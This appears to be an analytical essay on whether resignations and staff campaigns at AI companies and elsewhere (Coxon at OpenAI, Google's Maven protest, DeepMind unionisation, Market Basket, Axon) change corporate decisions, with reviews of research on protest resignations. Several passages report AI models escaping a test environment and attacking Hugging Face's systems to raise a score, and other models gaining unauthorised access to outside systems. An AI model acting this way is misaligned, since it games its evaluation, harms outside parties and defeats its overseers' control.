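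Coxon's resignation probably made AI risk more urgent to Congress for some weeks, and it gave Republicans such as Cruz an occasion to talk publicly about catastrophe. There is little sign that it led to a new bill or changed an existing one. Its effect could still grow, because a new Congress can take up unfinished drafts from the old one, but by then many other events will also have shaped members' views.

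### Whether Anthropic changed course

Anthropic had begun to slow some of its work before Coxon left. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. By 1 September it had paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also assigned some pretraining researchers to work on safeguards and said it would "say more in the coming weeks" about slowing down.

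Four days after Coxon's resignation, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He did not give the resignation as a reason. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and proposed coordination first among democracies and then worldwide.

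The next day Amodei told CNN, in remarks quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised a possible ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay would probably have appeared without Coxon, since the company had promised a statement on the subject a week before he posted, but he may have affected its timing or tone.

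On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, by StanislavKrym (2026), reproduces the key passage. The delay was mainly intended to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said that Anthropic had acted "proactively" and that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

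This statement is about the immediate decision. Amodei had cited the Hugging Face attack in September as one of his two reasons for slowing down at all, so the summer's incidents may well have influenced the policy even if no new incident triggered the delay. The statement also leaves open how much staff opinion or public pressure contributed.

Several other events explain the announcement's timing at least as well as Coxon's resignation nearly 12 weeks earlier. The industry's staff had called for slower development in July, and a new Congress was about to arrive. Anthropic had also completed its stock market debut less than two weeks before, so the announcement could no longer upset the offering. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone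 inside would probably expose a pretence that blatant. If that is right, the possibility of another public resignation like Coxon's helps keep the company honest in its public promises, even if Coxon's own resignation didn't prompt them.

The delay will probably have little effect on AI progress. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) explains in the group's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic was delaying one training run while its other research continued. He thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so a six-week delay was never likely to satisfy it.

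Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments could be right. A company that leads by three months and waits for six weeks may give up half its lead to a rival, yet the date when somebody builds a dangerous system hardly moves if everyone's research continues. Such a delay would be a large concession by the company that gives cautious staff little of what they want.

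Another measure in the same essay may matter more. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic described the wait as an experiment and could abandon it. Lifland also favours Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

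Anthropic changed its practices that autumn. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had started work, and Lotz reports that the company had also paused model launches. Anthropic kept its chief executive, continued its research and went public. Amodei still held that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". The changes fit a direction the company had taken before 8 September, and nobody has produced evidence that Coxon's resignation caused any of them.

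### Why some warnings travelled

Neither Coxon's argument nor its form was new. Leike's May 2024 post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), so Coxon's had about 28 times as many by that Sunday. The gap with Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic's safeguards team seven months earlier, was even larger.

Sharma announced his resignation on X in February 2026 with a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". It received roughly a million views. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes him on "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and on constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry. His job was closer to safety than Coxon's, but he was vaguer about what Anthropic was doing wrong, and much of his letter was about how he wanted to live.

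Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation the same week in an opinion article for The New York Times. She objected to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, whose users had given it what she called an "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected advertising revenue to weaken those promises over time. Her complaint was much more specific than Sharma's, and outsiders could check it. But it concerned privacy and manipulation, not catastrophe, and one resignation did little to change the financial case for advertising.

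David Robinson set out his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026, which also drew far less response than Coxon's posts. He wrote after the same security incidents, and only a month after Coxon had shown how large the audience could be, so a recent incident can't be enough to make a warning spread. Speaking first after an incident and using a form that people can share in a few seconds may matter more.

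The incidents surely still helped Coxon. People had just read about AI models breaking into real companies, so a claim that might have sounded like science fiction in February now had a recent example. The incidents had also made the executives more receptive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that Altman had called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and had said that companies might have to pace AI development. The chief executives of the leading companies were not talking like this when Leike resigned.

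According to paddo, Coxon stood out because colleagues confirmed what he said. One departing employee can be disgruntled or mistaken, but he is harder to dismiss when the head of alignment science at the same company agrees and attaches a number. This explains well why journalists and senators took him seriously, but it is less clear that it explains the post's view count. The post was already spreading fast on the first night, and its popularity may have drawn the colleagues in as much as they added to it.

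Lichtenberg adds a cause that had little to do with safety. American opinion had turned against data centres during 2026, and by September polls found that at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Many people were therefore ready to hear bad news about AI companies. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the attention Coxon received isn't evidence that he was right.

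Planning may have contributed too. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes of its posting, according to critics whom paddo cites. That suggests somebody briefed the press in advance, which is normal for anyone with a message. Coxon differed from the others in many ways, and luck plays a large part in what spreads online, so nobody could reliably repeat his success by copying any one feature of it.

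### Do warnings wear out?

Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, described Coxon's thread as another doomsday post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving capabilities, but that is for governments and companies to act on, and most of his readers had no obvious next step. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. If the predicted disaster doesn't happen by 2030, that reaction will become more common.

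The audience figures fell from 6.1 million in 2024 to about 1 million in February 2026, then rose to 169 million in September, so they don't show a steady decline. Earlier warnings may have helped Coxon by making the subject familiar. Audiences could still decline after such a peak, because the next researcher to resign has to say something more alarming or better documented to be news. Robinson's quieter reception is consistent with that.

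Some sceptics regard these warnings as advertising, because a technology that might end the world also sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. This objection is weak in Coxon's case, since he gave up equity, but it is more serious for the executives who agreed with him. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. By agreeing with Coxon, Amodei could present Anthropic as candid and keep control of how far it slowed. Hubinger and Marks may have been entirely sincere, but their candour could still have helped the company's image.

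## Other staff campaigns and group resignations

The two OpenAI episodes differed in the number of people involved, the support of managers and the cause. Staff at other organisations have protested, stopped work or resigned with different combinations of these three factors, and their cases help to separate the effects of each factor.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply the Pentagon with AI tools for Project Maven, which used software to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only in late February 2018. By mid-May nearly 4,000 had signed a petition to cancel the contract immediately and rule out future military work, and about a dozen were resigning, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). Executives debated the project with staff but kept defending it.

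On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her division that it would do no more Maven work after the contract ended in March 2019. By then the petition had more than 4,000 names, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The same month Google published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a survey of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers.

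The employees got less than they asked for, since Google let the contract run for another nine months and its principles allowed other military work. It was still a considerable win for a minority opposed by the head of the division. Only about one in 20 of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had signed.

The dozen resignations may have worked as a demonstration in Schelling's sense, because thousands of colleagues with the same demand still worked at the company. The timing is consistent with this, as executives seemed unmoved in mid-May and gave way less than three weeks later. But the petition and the bad publicity were also growing during those weeks.

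The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) attributes the result to the contract's small value. Maven was worth a few million dollars to a company that made most of its money from advertising. That figure understates Google's stake, because Greene was using such contracts to break into a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Still, Google could drop Maven and stay in that market. When it left the JEDI bidding months later, it gave its lack of some required certifications as one reason.

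The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the project continued. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Google's algorithms supported US forces in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Palantir, a data analytics firm, became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract at more than $1 billion by May 2025. US forces used the resulting software to help strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Google dropped the promise about weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025.

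The campaign succeeded for employees who did not want to work on drone warfare, but it mostly failed for those who did not want AI used in drone warfare at all. People who worry about catastrophic AI usually want that broader kind of result, which a single employer can't deliver.

### Dragonfly and other campaigns of 2018

In August 2018, Google employees learned from the press about Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China. About 1,400 of them signed a letter asking for more openness and a role in ethical reviews. Belfield quotes two of the employees who circulated the letter, who complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" because staff had to organise again for every dubious project.

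In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. Google's own privacy staff had objected to how the project was run, and Vice-President Mike Pence had publicly called on the company to drop it. The protesters' letter probably contributed, but they had powerful help, so this is a weaker example of staff leverage than Maven.

In the largest action that year, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day in November over sexual harassment, an issue unrelated to AI. According to Belfield, the walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their disputes with the company out of court.

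A far smaller group, of 50 AI researchers, won a quicker result in April 2018. They pledged to boycott all work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. As outsiders, the researchers could not threaten to leave, but they made a joint, conditional threat to withhold collaboration that KAIST wanted. Their demand was easy to meet, perhaps very easy if KAIST had never planned to build the weapons.

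Other campaigns achieved less. In June 2018, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters against their companies' dealings with US immigration agencies. Belfield still listed those disputes as unresolved in 2020.

Belfield attributed the successes mainly to the shortage of skilled people. Companies could not easily replace AI specialists or run for long without them. A company that serves the public, like Google, was also more vulnerable to bad publicity than one like Palantir, which depends on a few large clients. But Belfield warned that specialists' bargaining power might shrink as universities trained more of them, unless demand grew just as fast.

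### Google DeepMind in 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because they were scarce. Some DeepMind staff tested that claim in 2026.

That April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the total later reached about 1,000. The Next Web reported that the early signatories included 20 directors and vice-presidents, and more than 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate letter against the use of their research in weapons. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it was proud to work with the US military.

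This protest was much smaller than the one over Maven relative to the size of the company. Alphabet had more than 180,000 employees by 2026, so 1,000 signatures represented about 0.5 per cent of staff, roughly a tenth of the share in 2018. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, had already noted that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' position. Some employees did not know the letter existed.

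Google also had more to lose by conceding than before. The Next Web puts the market for classified AI work at tens of billions of dollars, and Google's main competitors had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, so the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Google had reason to expect the same treatment if it refused. It still withdrew from a $100 million military drone-swarm competition that spring after an internal ethics review.

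OpenAI conceded more over its own Pentagon deal. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may have influenced OpenAI more than the staff did, which would fit Belfield's remark about companies that sell to the public.

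In early May, Communication Workers Union members among DeepMind's London staff voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise their union and another, Unite, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Only union members took part, though some headlines described it as a vote by DeepMind's whole workforce, and the percentage doesn't show how many people voted.

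The workers wanted Google to end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries, restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Their campaign included the prospect of "research strikes", in which they would stop work on core products such as Gemini. For cautious staff, striking has clear advantages over resigning, because strikers keep their jobs, can return to work as soon as the company concedes, and can begin with one project and add others. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had always worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" for the company to drop them.

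On 19 May Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). In a statement carried by Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), the company said the unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists the same three subjects. Recognition would therefore give staff a standing organisation, but no formal right to negotiate over Google's work with the Pentagon.

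Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, had already stopped work on her own, using sick leave and holiday from the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. She resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Unlike Coxon, she objected to what her employer was doing at the time rather than to a future catastrophe.

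Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract, which banned staff for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company is now looking to amend those clauses, including for people who have already signed. Steinhorn writes for a publication of The Worker Agency, which sides with labour, and may give Liguori's campaign too much credit. If the report is right, though, one person's resignation moved DeepMind towards a small concession, while about 1,000 signatures had not moved Google towards a large one. OpenAI behaved similarly in May 2024, when it dropped its exit terms but kept its computing power.

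By 1 December 2026, the London staff, now about 1,200 people, had not yet voted on union recognition, and Google had not given up its military contracts. Liguori told Steinhorn that she was not saying a strike was close. Everyone Steinhorn spoke to thought the London researchers had unusual leverage, because they are hard to replace and DeepMind worries about losing them. They could have this leverage even if Google's staff in general have less than in 2018. But the researchers have not yet withheld any work together, so their leverage is untested.

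### The Market Basket revolt

The closest parallel to November 2023 is the staff protest at Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England. In June 2014 its board dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, after a long feud with relatives led by his cousin, Arthur S. Demoulas. Thousands of the roughly 25,000 employees, who had no union, joined protests led by senior managers to bring him back. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, the shelves of 71 stores emptied and customers boycotted the chain. In late August the cousin's side agreed to sell its 50.5% stake to Arthur T. and his allies for about $1.5 billion, and he returned to his job.

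Market Basket's large workforce and its managers, like those at OpenAI, made a single demand, and anyone could check whether it was met. But Market Basket's employees had already stopped the business, so the owners could see their losses grow each day and didn't have to guess whether the staff were bluffing. The owners also had a financial reason to give in, because doing so brought them $1.5 billion for their stakes, while OpenAI's outside directors had no stakes to sell.

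The employees wanted continuity but did not put profit first. Many defended Arthur T. because he kept prices low and paid good bonuses, and feared his cousin's side would take more money out of the company. An executive may win staff loyalty by protecting employees from owners, and in principle a cautious chief executive could do the same.

Market Basket's board tried again to remove Arthur T. in 2025, and this time it succeeded. His three sisters, who by then held most of the shares, sided with the board. In May the directors put him on leave, accusing him of planning another work stoppage, which he denied. They also suspended several of his senior allies, including leaders of the 2014 protest. In September they dismissed him. The two sides went to court over whether the dismissal was valid, but the stores stayed open and no comparable revolt followed that year.

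Two disputes over the same executive at the same company thus ended in opposite ways, 11 years apart. The board had learned to remove the likely organisers before they could act. In Granovetter's model, these are the people with the lowest thresholds for joining in. Employees may also have cared less this time, because a quarrel between the executive and his sisters is harder to take sides in than one with a cousin who seemed to want the company's cash.

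### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day and more than 1,200 by the next, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

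The organisers published signatories' names and employers but no totals by company. Of the 20 people at the top of the list, eight worked at Anthropic, four at Google, three at OpenAI, one at OpenAI's foundation, three at Meta and one at the start-up Thinking Machines. These 20 are prominent people, so their employers can't be used to infer how the other signatories divided. Senior signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

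In this case staff and executives both supported caution, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later. They also made no threats, so government officials could ignore their request without losing any employees.

The signatories argued that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone, so they asked for tools that could slow every company. This probably explains why executives could support the request, since they would give up much less if they expected rivals to face the same limits. John Schulman, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment. He said he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved, which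 would have required more of the signatories' own employers.

The statement is therefore good evidence that managers will join a cautious campaign on some terms. It shows little about whether managers and staff together could overcome a decision-maker who resisted, because nobody tried. A harder test would have been a pledge by the same 1,200 people to stop work on automated AI research by a certain date unless their companies agreed on limits.

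### Two groups that left

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company in December 2020. Around a dozen colleagues left with him or over the next few months, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. Several had worked on safety, and the founders have said that differences over how to develop AI safely were a main reason they left. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to pursue one's own with people one trusts.

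Unlike the people who left in 2024, those in this exit left at about the same time and went to the same place. Their departure still did not change OpenAI's course. OpenAI deepened its partnership with Microsoft and released ChatGPT in November 2022. The founders could have made a strong threat, but they left without setting any conditions.

The people who left OpenAI for the sake of caution and built Anthropic had a large effect on the industry. Anthropic gave later leavers such as Leike a well-equipped place to work, and OpenAI's directors approached it about a merger in November 2023. It also added another strong competitor to the race that Coxon complained of when he resigned from the company. Its record on military AI is similarly mixed. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's broader terms in 2026, but by then, CSIS reports, its Claude models were already supplying the language abilities of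 the software for Maven, the project Google's staff had protested against.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lost most of its AI ethics board in June 2022, in a dispute over drones carrying Tasers. The board consisted of outside advisers, so its members were not giving up their main jobs. People sometimes cite the case as proof that resignations work, because nine of the 11 members resigned and Axon halted the project. The order of events makes this less clear:

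- In May a majority of the board advised Axon against even a limited trial of the drones with police.
- On Thursday 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones to stop mass shootings. The board publicly objected the same day.
- On Sunday 5 June the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon was pausing the project.
- On Monday 6 June the nine members published their joint resignation.

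The published resignation came a day after the pause, so it can't have caused it. But Smith already knew that some members were leaving, because he expressed regret about their decision when he announced the pause. That decision may have influenced him, along with the board's public objection and three days of widespread criticism. The nine resigned even though Axon had backed down, saying they had lost faith in the company as a partner. They probably had more effect while they were still on the board and could tell the public that Axon was ignoring their advice.

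### Comparing the cases

| Case | How many acted | Was management with them? | Caution or continuity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | 747 of about 770 staff | Yes | Continuity | Board reinstated the chief executive |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Thousands of about 25,000 staff, and customers | Yes, most senior managers | Continuity | Chief executive returned as part of a buyout |
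| Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000, about 5% of staff | No | Caution | Google let the contract lapse, and others took over the work |
| Dragonfly, 2018–19 | About 1,400 | No | Caution | Google ended the project, also under political pressure |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | 50 outside researchers | No | Caution | University ruled out autonomous weapons |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | About 1,000 signatures across Google, under 1% of staff | No, apart from some directors and vice-presidents | Caution | Google kept the Pentagon deal; union ballot still to come |
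| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Over 1,200 across several companies | Yes | Caution | Two companies endorsed it; no new federal law by the end of November |
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | About a dozen | No | Caution | OpenAI continued as before and gained a rival |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | 9 of 11 advisers | No | Caution | Company paused the project a day before the public resignation |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 14 by August | No | Caution | Commercial course barely changed, but OpenAI dropped its exit terms |

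The table shows that campaigns for caution sometimes succeed. Google's staff won a large part of what they wanted over Maven, and KAIST gave way to 50 people. Neither campaign had management's support, so staff can win without it. Numbers clearly help, but they don't decide the outcome alone. Five per cent of the workforce was enough at Google in 2018, whereas more than 1,200 people, including several chief scientists, have not yet secured a law.

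The most informative comparison is between the staff protests at Google in 2018 and 2026. The cause was nearly the same and management opposed the staff both times, so neither factor can explain why the company gave way only in 2018. In 2026 a much smaller share of the staff protested, and Google stood to lose far more by refusing the Pentagon. Because these two changes happened together, the comparison can't show which mattered more. Both fit the view that a decision-maker weighs the loss from refusing staff demands against the loss from conceding to them.

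The table best supports that explanation, but it is easy to apply after the fact. Once the outcome is known, any demand a company granted can look like a small sacrifice, and any it refused like a large one. The Next Web's account of Maven has some of this weakness. The explanation would be more convincing if somebody had estimated in advance how much each company would lose by conceding, and had predicted the outcomes from that.

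The table's ten cases also cover only four of the eight possible combinations of size, management support and cause. Both campaigns for continuity were large and had management's support, so the table can't separate the appeal of continuity from the effect of that support. The table also has no case in which a majority of a company's staff, together with its managers, threatened to leave for the sake of caution.

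The choice of cases also skews the comparison. A staff revolt becomes famous when it is dramatic, and it is more likely to be dramatic if it wins. Boards often dismiss chief executives without a revolt, and few people outside New England noticed when Market Basket's staff failed to repeat theirs. Both campaigns for continuity won, but that does not show how often such revolts succeed. Campaigns for caution have a similar problem, since there must be many petitions that managers refused and reporters never heard about.

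A research strike at DeepMind would fill one of the gaps. Staff who are hard to replace would be demanding very costly restraint from a management that opposed them. If most of the 1,200 took part and Google still kept its military contracts, that would be much stronger evidence than any case so far that companies resist caution as such.

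## What studies of resignations and turnover show

Some researchers have studied hundreds or thousands of resignations, so their results depend less on famous cases. Most were not studying whether resigning changes a decision, so their results are only indirect evidence on that question.

### Officials who resign in protest

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's book *Resignation in Protest* (1975) examined senior US officials who resigned during the twentieth century. It counted officials as protesters if they criticised the government in a way that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" between six months before leaving and two years after. Only 8.7% did so, according to Shapiro's 1976 review of the book in a Canadian law journal.

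Protesters' careers suffered. Only 3% of them ever regained a government post as senior as the one they had left, compared with 20% of those who resigned quietly. These percentages are based on small numbers: the smallest group consistent with all of them is 34 protesters among about 390 resigners, in which case the 3% is one person.

In Britain, 53.8% of those who resigned went public. Of these, 45.2% later returned to an equal or higher post, compared with a similar 41.7% of those who resigned quietly. Weisband and Franck attributed this to British ministers keeping their seats in Parliament when they leave the cabinet, so they still have a platform and a political base. In bargaining terms, they have a better outside option.

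AI researchers look more like the British ministers than the American officials. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Leike would all count as protesters under the book's definition, and they make up about a fifth of the roughly 14 people Kokotajlo estimates left. Leike went straight to a senior job at Anthropic. Fear for their careers therefore probably deters safety staff less than it deterred the American officials, although OpenAI's exit terms gave its staff a separate reason to keep quiet.

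Weisband and Franck thought protest improved public debate even when it failed or the protester was wrong, but they did not tally how often it changed policy. The cases Shapiro discusses had different outcomes. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned instead. Shapiro credits them with helping to force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes and accept a new prosecutor, and with getting the House impeachment inquiry started. Anthony Eden's resignation as British foreign secretary in 1938, by contrast, didn't end the policy of appeasing Hitler. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had an audience in Congress, which could remove the president, whereas Eden's party had a secure majority and stood by the prime minister.

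Even the Watergate success depended partly on an official who stayed. Robert Bork, next in line, dismissed Cox and remained in office because he feared more resignations would cripple the Justice Department. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both advised him to stay. Bork then kept the prosecution team running and appointed Cox's replacement.

Shapiro objects that the book's statistics can't explain why protesters so rarely returned. Some may have lost their chance because their party lost power, and others may no longer have wanted a government job. The definition also misclassifies people. It counts Thomas Jefferson as a quiet resigner because he left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without criticising Washington in public, but he went on to lead the opposition and defeat the policies he disliked.

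A count of resignations also leaves out every threat to resign that worked, because the person who made it stayed. When the Reagan administration planned lie-detector tests for officials with access to secrets, Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters he would leave the day the government told him it didn't trust him. The White House quickly backed down. Shultz's threat had more effect than most protest resignations.

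Later counts suggest that resigning over principle has become less unusual in Washington. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark 2022) reports that more than 100 federal officials did so during the first Trump administration. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, a tally by the watchdog group CREW, lists 72 in the months after the second term began. CREW included only people who left publicly after being asked to do something they believed was illegal or broke their oath. These figures can't be compared with Weisband and Franck's 8.7%, because they are not shares of all resignations and many of the officials were probably less senior. Neither count records how often the government dropped the disputed order or policy.

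### Directors who leave over a disagreement

Resignations by company directors are easier to study because, since 2004, US rules have required listed companies to disclose within four days if a director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, searched 54,404 filings by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024 and found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives, four of which the companies attributed to a disagreement.

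The true number must be higher. When the investor Peter Thiel left the board of Meta, for instance, the company mentioned no dispute in its filing, but later reports described his frustration with its spending on virtual reality. Eckstein and Granov explain that directors who speak out risk lawsuits and a reputation as "troublemakers", while companies want to protect their share price. In *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues add that directors may hide their reasons to protect their own shares and business relationships. Any study that compares public protesters with quiet leavers therefore has some silent protesters in the second group.

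*Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) comes closest to testing whether protest works. Dewally and Peck used press reports from between 1990 and 2003 to collect 52 announcements that outside directors (those with no other tie to the company) were resigning. In 26 cases the reason suggested a conflict, and in the other 26 the directors said they were too busy or had personal reasons. Dewally and Peck compared both groups with 52 companies where a director had left without any announcement.

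| | Conflict | Busy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting a loss beforehand | 53.9% | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| Share price against the market, six months after | +27.9% | −4.4% | −5.0% |
| Share price against the market, twelve months after | +3.6% | −8.4% | −4.1% |
| Chief executive or other top managers changed within a year | 57.7% | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| New defences against a takeover within a year | 34.6% | 7.7% | 5.8% |

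Share prices fell by an average of 3.1% relative to the market in the three days around a conflict announcement. Over the next six months they more than recovered, and well over half of the companies replaced a top manager. Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism forces boards to act.

The gap in management changes is very large, but it is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. More than half of the conflict companies had been losing money, and their shares had trailed the market by an average of 40% over the previous year. Boards often replace managers after results like those, whether or not a director resigns. Dewally and Peck controlled for performance and still found a link, but they had only 104 cases for a long list of controls. They also concede that the directors may have left because they saw the changes coming, or that the director who resigned had been blocking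 them, in which case leaving would have helped the other side.

The share price recovery is even less convincing. It was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level and had mostly disappeared after a year. Some of it may have been an ordinary rebound after a period of poor performance.

Dewally and Peck also use "conflict" broadly. Going by their percentages, about 12 of the 26 announcements included complaints about uncooperative management. Seven gave no reason, and they counted these as conflicts because investors reacted badly to them.

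Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen found less encouraging results when they examined 181 board disputes between 1995 and 2006 that ended with at least one director leaving. Gerdes reports in *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article about a draft of the study, that share prices fell on the news, and fell further when the departing director was an insider. The companies performed poorly for up to a year before and after the dispute, and had a higher risk of losing their stock exchange listing. Agrawal and Chen (2017) is the final version, published under the same title. The results are evidence against the idea that a public dispute usually fixes a company's problems.

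Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The dark side of outside directors*, found that companies did worse after directors left unexpectedly, with weaker results and more corrections to their accounts. They argue that directors leave when they expect trouble, to protect their reputations or avoid extra work, so the finding doesn't show that the departures caused the decline. Safety researchers may also resign when they see a company becoming more reckless. The company would then look more reckless after they left, even if their leaving had no effect.

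### How much turnover hurts a company

Management researchers have studied what organisations lose when people leave, mostly by comparing staff turnover rates with measures of performance such as profit, productivity and customer service. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a better estimate than any single study.

*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (2013) combined 48 samples and found an average correlation of −0.03. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance fell in perfect step with rising turnover, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. At −0.03, differences in turnover account for about a tenth of 1% of the differences in performance. The link was stronger for managers, at −0.08, and for measures of quality and safety, at −0.12, though even the last of these accounts for only about 1.4%. ("Safety" here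 does not mean the risks of advanced AI.)

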